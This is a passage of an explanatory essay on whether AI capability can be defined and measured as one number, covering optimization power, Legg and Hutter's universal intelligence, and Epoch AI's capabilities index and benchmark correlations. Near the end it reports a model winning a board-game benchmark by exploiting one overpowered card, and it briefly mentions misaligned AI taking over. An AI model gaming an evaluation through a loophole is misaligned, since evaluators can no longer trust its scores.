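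The philosopher Toby Ord faced the same objection in a more general form. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) treats AGI much as Irving treated the Bay Area, as a target that is more useful from far away than from nearby. For his own planning, Ord uses a threshold of dramatic change to civilisation, such as the point when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

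A commenter on *Broad Timelines* replied that these examples differ widely from one another and are also vague. People could argue for years over whether AI was able to take over, just as they have over AGI, and it is unclear how anyone would distinguish the permanently unemployable from the unemployed. These milestones would also become less useful as they approached.

Ord accepted that his examples are vague and might be reached at different times, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If he forecast when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to his deadline. The date might also depend on an irrelevant detail, such as whether people insist on a human in 1% of remote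 jobs for legal or personal reasons, however capable AI becomes.

That answer works well for the decisions Ord has in mind. He estimates that a book started now has about a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, and moving the threshold by a year would probably not change whether it was worth writing. The answer works less well for a company or government that has promised to act when AI crosses a line, because the people bound by the promise will be arguing over whether AI has crossed it. They need something an outsider can measure, even if it is a rough substitute for what they fear.

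## Whether one number can be defined in principle

A company that has promised to act at a threshold needs a scale that outsiders would read the same way it does. Anyone can apply the formula for optimization power to any agent with any goal, but it requires a baseline and a ranking of outcomes, and a score for more than one task also requires weights. If people have to choose these, the number will partly depend on their choices.

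### What would have happened anyway

In the switch game, an agent that turns on 18 of 20 switches scores 12.3 bits, provided that each switch would otherwise be on half the time. Suppose each would be on 90% of the time instead. There are 190 ways to have exactly 18 on and 20 ways to have exactly 19, so the chance of 18 or more without the agent is

190 × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.285 + 0.270 + 0.122 = 0.677.

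The same result is now worth log₂(1 / 0.677) ≈ 0.56 bits.

| Chance that each switch is on without the agent | Chance of 18 or more | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 6 quadrillion | 52.5 bits |
| 50% | about 1 in 4,970 | 12.3 bits |
| 90% | about 2 in 3 | 0.56 bits |

Changing the baseline can't reverse the order of two results within one game, because 19 or more switches can never be more likely than 18 or more. However, it can reverse the order of results from different games. An agent that opens a lock with 1,000 equally likely combinations scores 10 bits, which is less than the switch agent scores on the 50% baseline but far more than the switch agent scores on the 90% baseline.

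The best reply is that the baseline is an empirical fact. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, a defender of Yudkowsky's measure explains it as an application of Bayes' rule that measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. Someone could count how often the switches are on when nobody touches them, and if the answer is 90% of the time, 0.56 bits is right and 12.3 is wrong.

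That settles the toy case, but in the real world it is much harder to count the outcomes that would occur without the agent's intervention. Another commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The baseline should reflect this, but setting it requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had raised a related puzzle in 2012. The outcomes are states of the whole world, including whether the agent exists. A world that contains a powerful agent but is otherwise the same as it would have been without one may be impossible, so someone has to decide which features of the two worlds to match.

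For an AI model, "without the agent" could mean, for example, random typing, a person doing the same job or the company's previous model. Each is a reasonable baseline for some purpose. Any chatbot that writes a grammatical page scores thousands of bits against random typing, while an excellent new model might score only one or two bits against its predecessor.

### Bits in chess and bits in medicine

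A bit is a halving of probability in every domain, and bits from independent tasks add up. A 1-in-4 result and a 1-in-8 result together are a 1-in-32 result, so 2 bits and 3 bits make 5. In that sense, bits from different domains are comparable. However, the number of bits a task offers depends heavily on how many wrong answers are possible.

Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. The agent scores 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66 if it can handle twenty, for the same obvious answer.

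A reader called Toby put a more awkward case to Yudkowsky in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One program has to output ten million identical binary digits, and another has to output ten million that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first problem, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so a program that can compose music scores lower than a few lines of code that repeat a digit.

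Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks easy only because people immediately see the short program. A mind that could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find the first problem harder than the second. He wanted to build the everyday idea of an impressive solution from optimization power, and had never said the two were the same.

This keeps the formula consistent, but the result no longer measures how hard a task is for minds that don't guess at random, which is what employers and forecasters want to know. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* compares finding the number that must be added to x to give z with finding the true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, yet a pocket calculator can do the first, while the second is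 very hard in general. Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that to measure impressiveness "you have to talk quite a bit about humans", although he had hoped to avoid a human standard.

Adding bits across domains also produces odd totals. Suppose a chess program wins 1,000 games at 10 bits each, and a medical AI scores 200 bits for finding one new drug. The chess program leads by 10,000 bits to 200, and it can double its total by winning another 1,000 games. The formula doesn't specify how many chess wins should equal one new drug, so someone has to decide.

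### Trials, computers and money

A program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess typically reaches about 20 bits after a million guesses, and each doubling of that number adds roughly one more bit. With unlimited time, the program can get the maximum score by trying every possibility.

One answer, from the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, is to score the whole system, including the program, its hardware and the time it has. An exhaustive search that hasn't found a good solution by the deadline scores almost nothing. This makes the number well defined, but the same search program can get different scores for ten minutes and ten years, so somebody must choose the deadline.

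In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012), another reader proposed bits per second as a measure but pointed out that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would raise its score a billionfold without making it intelligent.

Legg and Hutter take the opposite view in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and deliberately leave resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency important, but as a separate quantity. This seems the cleanest answer to the objection about resources, but it takes two numbers to describe a system that can do a job only with enormous resources.

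Hanson objected that wealth and power also produce improbable results. Armstrong accepts that, by this measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He doesn't consider this a flaw, because he wants to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it might be in other circumstances. That is a good reply for someone worried about what an AI will do to the world, but a poor one for someone who wants to date an advance in AI, since giving an existing model a large bank account would raise its score even though the model itself had not improved.

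### Counting how much better a result is

A score in bits depends on how outcomes are ranked and ignores how much better one is than another. Armstrong objected that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and such an AI would be nothing to fear. A reader replied that in this case the problem leaves little room for improvement, and the high score correctly reflects how rare the improvement was. This reply defends the score as a measure of rarity, but Armstrong was asking about consequences.

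The obvious fix is to use utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome, but their scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in degrees Celsius. Adding 3 to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, should therefore not change the score.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best accounts for 3/6 of the total, which gives a score of 1 bit. Adding a catastrophe worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening changes the best outcome's share to 1,003/4,006 and raises the score to almost 2 bits. An impossible event shouldn't change the score in either direction. The post describes this effect as a fall in the score,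 but on its definition the score rises towards Yudkowsky's original figure.

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) links utility to bits in a different way. Suppose outcomes are described in a code where each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the expected length of the description. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a unit, because multiplying all the utilities by five multiplies the bits saved by five without changing what the agent does.

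In August 2023 a follow-up to the May post listed what a good measure ought to satisfy. It compares the probabilities of the outcomes under the baseline with their probabilities after an action, and has six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
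4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If an agent randomises between two actions, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The seventh requirement is informal: the measure should be interesting, and not just expected utility under another name. It turns out that the first six nearly rule this out. By the sixth, an action's score must be an average of fixed scores for the individual outcomes. By the fifth, those averages must rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the utilities themselves, up to a choice of zero and unit. The fourth requirement puts the zero at the baseline, so only the unit remains. One way to choose it is to pick two reference outcomes,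 x₁ and x₂, with x₁ the better:

score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility at the baseline) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)).

The Celsius scale works in the same way, with the freezing and boiling points of water as its reference points. Every thermometer can use those same two points, but agents with different goals have no such shared reference. If one agent wants to prove theorems and another wants to make money, nobody can say which two outcomes for the first are as far apart as a given two for the second. A subtler choice of unit might still turn out to be informative, so the result doesn't quite prove that no good measure exists.

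Anyone who wants something other than rescaled utility probably has to drop a requirement, and existing proposals each do.

| Measure | What it counts | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | How rare a result at least this good is | 1, 4, 5 |
| Utility-weighted bits | The share of baseline utility from results at least this good | 1, 4, 5 |
| A ratio based on a proposal by Alex Altair | The change in expected utility, divided by the size of its baseline value | 3 |
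| Scott Garrabrant's measure | The smallest disturbance that would do at least as well | 6 |

Yudkowsky's measure fails the fifth requirement in a case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes scores higher, at 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2.

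Garrabrant's measure gives up averaging. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to find the smallest change to the baseline that would raise expected utility as much as the action did. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The score is

½ log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits.

If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to act, its chance of success is 70% and its score is 0.13 bits, which is about a sixth of its score when it always acts, rather than half. That may be acceptable, and Garrabrant's proposal is probably the most promising of these. But it still needs a baseline, as do all the others in the table.

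### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the baseline altogether and supplies the weights that Yudkowsky lacked. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a game of chess or a job.
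- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

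The definition works well for some of the earlier cases. The rewards define success, so nobody has to guess the agent's preferences. Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so it ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition isn't a test. Mathematicians have a useful definition of randomness, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. That is fair, but the weights are a problem even in theory. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A program describing an office's work would presumably be far longer than 100 bits,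 so the work that most AGI forecasts are about would barely affect the score.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a translator to any program, but even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

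Suppose there are only two environments, P and Q. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in P and 0.2 in Q, and agent B has an expected reward of 0.3 in P and 0.8 in Q.

| | Length of P | Length of Q | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Second machine | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.039 | 0.105 |

The agents behave identically in both rows, and the more intelligent one is A on the first machine and B on the second.

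Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a change of machine can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine, close to zero. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. On a new machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, the same agent scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

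This problem is less severe for prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because its effect becomes negligible with enough data. But an agent has to act before it has that data. If its starting assumptions make every unfamiliar action look disastrous, it may never try one, and so never learn that the assumptions were wrong.

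A defender can say that these machines are rigged and that a sensible person would choose a simple, natural one. A little evidence supports this. Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test on a simple reference machine called BF, and report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it behaved sensibly and that minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. It is encouraging that this was the first machine they tried, but they tried no others.

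Defining "natural" is harder. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports a suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Markus Müller tried to base the choice on how readily each machine could imitate the others, but the long-run average he needed doesn't exist. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard. This requirement also doesn't exclude much. The machine that makes AIXI perform badly divides the weight of everything else by 1,000, which is equivalent to making every other program only about ten bits longer.

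### Working with a convention

Yudkowsky fell back on a partial ordering of minds, but even that isn't possible if all environments count. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, one can describe an environment that leads both to the point where they differ and from then on rewards only one of them. GPT-5 is therefore more capable than GPT-4 only if one leaves out environments that reward GPT-4's mistakes. Everybody rightly leaves them out, but the ranking then depends on which environments people care about.

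Capability can be a well-defined number for anyone who has chosen the baseline, preferences and weights that their measure needs, but nobody has found a neutral way to choose them. This rules out a unit of capability that all minds would have to accept, though a single number could still be a useful convention. Statisticians publish a single inflation figure even though there is no neutral basket of goods for measuring it. The figure works because prices usually move together closely enough for different sensible baskets to give similar answers. A single score for AI could work in the same way if the abilities of actual systems also rise together.

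## Whether benchmark data show one dimension

Researchers use benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outsiders run on new models, to find out whether AI systems' abilities rise together as prices do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has combined dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score.

### How the index works

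Averaging a model's benchmark scores would reward models that had taken only easy tests, and few models have taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They dealt with the gaps by borrowing from item response theory, which was developed to compare students who sit different exams. The formula is

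score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

- C is the model's capability, which is the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

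Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and A has a difficulty of 130. Model X was tested only on A and scored 73%, which puts its capability at 140. Model Y also scored 73% on A, so its capability is also 140, but it scored 27% on B, which puts B's difficulty at 150. Model Z was tested only on B and scored 73%, which puts its capability at 160, 20 points above X.

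Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum and no mark for human ability, and fixing two scores does not establish whether a point means the same amount everywhere on it.

| Model | Released | ECI |
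|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others come from data Epoch collected on 1 September. Epoch changed its statistical method between the two sources, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

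According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch fitted the faster trend to record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the trend predicts a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the expected range, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

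The data determine how much each benchmark counts in the index, which partly addresses the complaint that any total depends on somebody's choice of weights. But people still choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet too easy and widely used, and it warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

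### How well one number fits

The formula assumes that capability is a single number. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. The assumption can still be a good approximation, and one way to check is to compare the formula's predicted scores with the real ones. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

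Another check, which doesn't use the formula, compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. Epoch AI did this for each pair of 17 benchmarks (its description of the method counts 15). A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models' ranks on one benchmark are thus almost as informative about their ranks in other categories as about their ranks in the same category.

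Some of these correlations are based on very little data, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. This makes individual pairs unreliable, but chance alone would not produce a median of 0.73 across all of them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the fewest combinations of benchmarks that can describe most of the differences between models. It works in steps:

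1. Give each benchmark a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores.
2. Choose the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible from model to model. This combination is the first component.
3. Find the next combination in the same way, but require its totals to be uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on.

Epoch found that the first component captured about half of the variance in its data. All its weights were positive, so a model that did better on any benchmark got a higher total. The weights were also fairly even, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, among the benchmarks that made up most of the total. Only one other component exceeded the level expected from random data, and it did so narrowly.

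Epoch first estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. This may exaggerate how well the benchmarks agree, because the estimates follow the pattern in the known scores.

Researchers had already tried factor analysis, a related method that psychologists use to look for the abilities behind human test results. An early study by Burnell and colleagues in 2023 found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another by Ilić found one. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, and notes that psychologists needed decades to develop a set that covers most of human intelligence.

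More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The results were much less consistent when ten models took three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as images, and 0.99 when the images came with text that added no new information.

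Unlike the models, people did better with pictures than with text. On a test of abstract patterns, they averaged 81% with pictures and about 43% with symbols, although different people took the two versions. If both versions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, the ECI formula implies that the same version should be easier for everyone. A single scale that works well among models may therefore fail when people are added, which matters for AGI because it is defined by comparing AI with people.

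A component analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares, because it describes only the differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model in a dataset had scored zero, that ability would have added no variance, and the data could still have looked perfectly one-dimensional.

### Claudiness

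The other component that stood out gives high weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, doing simulated office work or running a factory in the game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The post describes this as the profile of a model that is good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and, oddly, mathematics. One of the author's colleagues identified the model as Claude.

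The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The errors in the ECI formula's predictions show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. For Google's Gemini models, roughly the reverse was true.

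The weakness in mathematics didn't last. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier, while its successor Fable 5 reached 88% in mid-2026 and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Fable 5's ECI was 3.8 points above GPT-5.5's. If the tier has about the same slope as ARC-AGI, a lead of that size would turn 75% into 87%, so Fable 5 did about as well in mathematics as its general score would suggest. (FrontierMath contributes to the ECI, so this isn't an independent check.)

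### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two extreme explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve the model at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take unrelated work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that are good at many things.

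Benchmark scores look much the same in a deep world, where one improvement raises many scores, as in a contingent world, where developers work on each skill separately. For example, either world would produce a table like the one Google published when it released Gemini 3, in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks.

AI research has produced both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

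The correlations between benchmark scores could have a common cause simpler than a machine IQ. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that much of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) might come from an increase in how long a text models can reason over coherently. This would help with long proofs, large programs and a week's office correspondence. Epoch still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question in August 2026.

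The choice of benchmarks also tends to make capability look one-dimensional. Companies compete on widely used tests, so if abilities rise together only because companies pay to improve each of them, those tests also measure the abilities that companies are most likely to pay for. An ability that no company works on is less likely to have a popular benchmark, so its failure to rise with the others would be missing from the data.

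### Why release dates matter

Newer phones tend to have better cameras and more storage than older ones, so the two features are correlated across fifteen years of phones, even though adding storage doesn't improve the camera. Two unrelated abilities of AI models can likewise be correlated because newer models tend to be better at both.

Suppose a model's scores on two abilities are

X₁ = T + U₁ and X₂ = T + U₂.

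T depends only on the release date and is the same for both abilities, because developers improve both at the same pace. U₁ and U₂ are the model's own strengths and weaknesses, and they are independent of T and of each other. If T has a variance of 4 across all the models, and U₁ and U₂ each have a variance of 1, then the correlation between the two scores is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Among models released on the same date, T is constant and the correlation is zero, because the two abilities are related only in that both improve over time.

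The correlation therefore depends on the period the data cover. If progress is steady and releases are evenly spaced, halving the period divides the variance of T by four.

| Period covered | Variance of T | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A single date | 0 | 0 |

This seriously weakens the evidence for a general component. If ten otherwise unrelated abilities all correlate at 0.8 with one another, their first component captures (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 82% of the variance, and its weights are all positive and equal. In Epoch's real data, the first component captured about half the variance. A contingent world could easily produce everything Epoch found in that component.

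Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and says it helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ, such as FrontierMath and METR's time horizon. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer model higher.

The size of a model can have the same effect as its date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which seemed mostly to reflect model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and this statistical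 model fitted the data better for its complexity than the ordinary factor analysis.

This shows that a general factor can largely reflect size, but it doesn't show that the abilities are separate. In a deep world, a larger model might do better at everything because its size gives it more of the one underlying ability. Removing the effect of size would then also remove the ability the analysis was meant to detect. Controlling for release date has the same problem, since newer models may have more general ability.

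### Three ways to tell the worlds apart

More benchmark scores of the usual kind won't settle the matter. The two worlds do make different predictions about three other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Models released at the same time | Those ahead on one ability tend to be ahead on others | Being ahead on one ability reveals little about others |
| Unusual tasks that nobody trained for | Scores rise along with the ECI | Scores stay about the same |
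| Training on one skill alone | Unrelated skills improve too | Only that skill and close relatives improve |

Comparing models released in the same month removes the effect of time. Twelve models in Epoch's data came out in July 2026, and their ECIs ranged from 145 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 162 for Claude Opus 5, a gap larger than a year's progress at the frontier.

But a positive correlation among those twelve wouldn't prove that the world is deep. Among phones released in the same year, expensive ones tend to have both better cameras and more storage. Flagship AI models likewise get more computing power and training than cheap ones, and their developers can use the extra to improve each ability separately.

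Comparing only flagships reduces that problem, but flagships can be too close in general ability for the test to work well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, had ECIs half a point apart. If general ability had a variance of only 0.1 among flagships, and each score had an additional independent variance of 1, the correlation between scores would be 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09, even in a deep world. The test works best with models that cost about the same to develop but differ clearly in general ability, and such models are hard to find.

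The ranking of the leading models of autumn 2026 depends on which benchmarks are used. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, on the assumptions behind the ECI. Yet the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of tests, puts Fable 5.1 well ahead of Astra. Both sets of benchmarks are reasonable, and the 99% figure doesn't account for the choice between them. No sensible index would put GPT-4 ahead of either model, so one dimension describes progress over several years much better than it describes the differences between current rivals.

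Epoch AI proposed looking at unusual tasks, and has since published several relevant results. *Mystery Game Puzzles* is a benchmark of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, in which models have to find the one best move. Epoch keeps the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it. It reports that models have improved on the benchmark, although it seems unlikely that anyone trained them on this game. Models also do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones when they have to write a large program from scratch. Both results are hard to explain in a purely contingent world, where abilities improve together only because developers train models for each of them.

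The evidence from a board game is less clear. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rules and a list of all the cards, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes. An expert player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far lower and barely improved with practice.

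Newer models started from somewhat higher scores than the previous year's models, as we would expect in a deep world. But the estimates were noisy, and Epoch thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5's ECI is more than five points higher. In July 2026 Epoch interpreted the results as evidence that AI was still fairly limited by its training data.

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It had found and exploited a single overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports. Probably no one trained Astra to look for that card, so its discovery is some evidence of a more general skill. But finding one loophole is different from playing the game well, and Astra may have been trained on many other games. Epoch AI now plots each model's score on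 the game against the score its ECI predicts. Similar charts for many obscure tasks would be a good test of the deep world.

The most direct experiment would be to take two copies of a model, give one extra training in a single skill, such as mathematics, and compare the two on other tasks, such as reading maps or handling customer complaints. Commercial models can't replace this experiment, because their developers train them on many things at once.

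Epoch AI argues that Anthropic's concentration on coding agents produced excellent agents that were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that training in one skill has limited effects on others. It calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. Even that isn't conclusive, because the companies could be buying data for one industry and also getting improvements in others.

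The results fit a mixture of general and specialized ability better than either alone. Models improve at some tasks that nobody seems to have trained them for, but they still have strengths that match their developers' priorities. It is unclear how quickly the gains on untrained tasks shrink as tasks become less like the training data or harder to check.

### What each world means for an AGI forecast

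Suppose models score 20% on a task with a slope of 0.1 that no company is working on. Going from 20% to 80% requires a gain of 28 ECI points. In a deep world, that would take about two years at the recent rate of 14 points a year, without any company having to work on the task specifically. A forecaster could therefore treat most missing abilities as harder tests on the same scale. The date of AGI would depend mainly on how fast the general ability improved and how hard the hardest required task was.

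In a contingent world, the score stays near 20% until someone pays to improve it, however high the ECI rises. A forecaster would have to ask, for each required ability, whether companies want to improve it, whether suitable training data exist, and how long the work would take. Abilities that companies can sell would probably arrive early, possibly years before unprofitable ones.

The definition of AGI matters more in a contingent world. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" roughly covers the abilities that are profitable to develop, so AI could meet that definition while many unprofitable abilities were still poor. A definition that requires every task would not be met until AI had the ability that companies cared about least. In a deep world, AI would still meet the strict definition later, but the same underlying progress would lead it to meet both.

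Progress needn't be slow in a contingent world. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving across the board as long as developers can afford to work on all of them at once. The two worlds would differ more if investment fell. Each improvement in a contingent world needs its own funding, so a developer short of money would have to neglect some abilities. In a deep world, one successful project could still improve them all.

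In either case, a forecaster needs to know whether abilities outside the benchmarks keep up with those inside them. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The work may just be a harder test on the same scale, which the next few models will pass. It may also require abilities that the benchmarks leave out, in which case models with a higher ECI could still fall short.

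## Whether a capability trend can be extrapolated to a threshold

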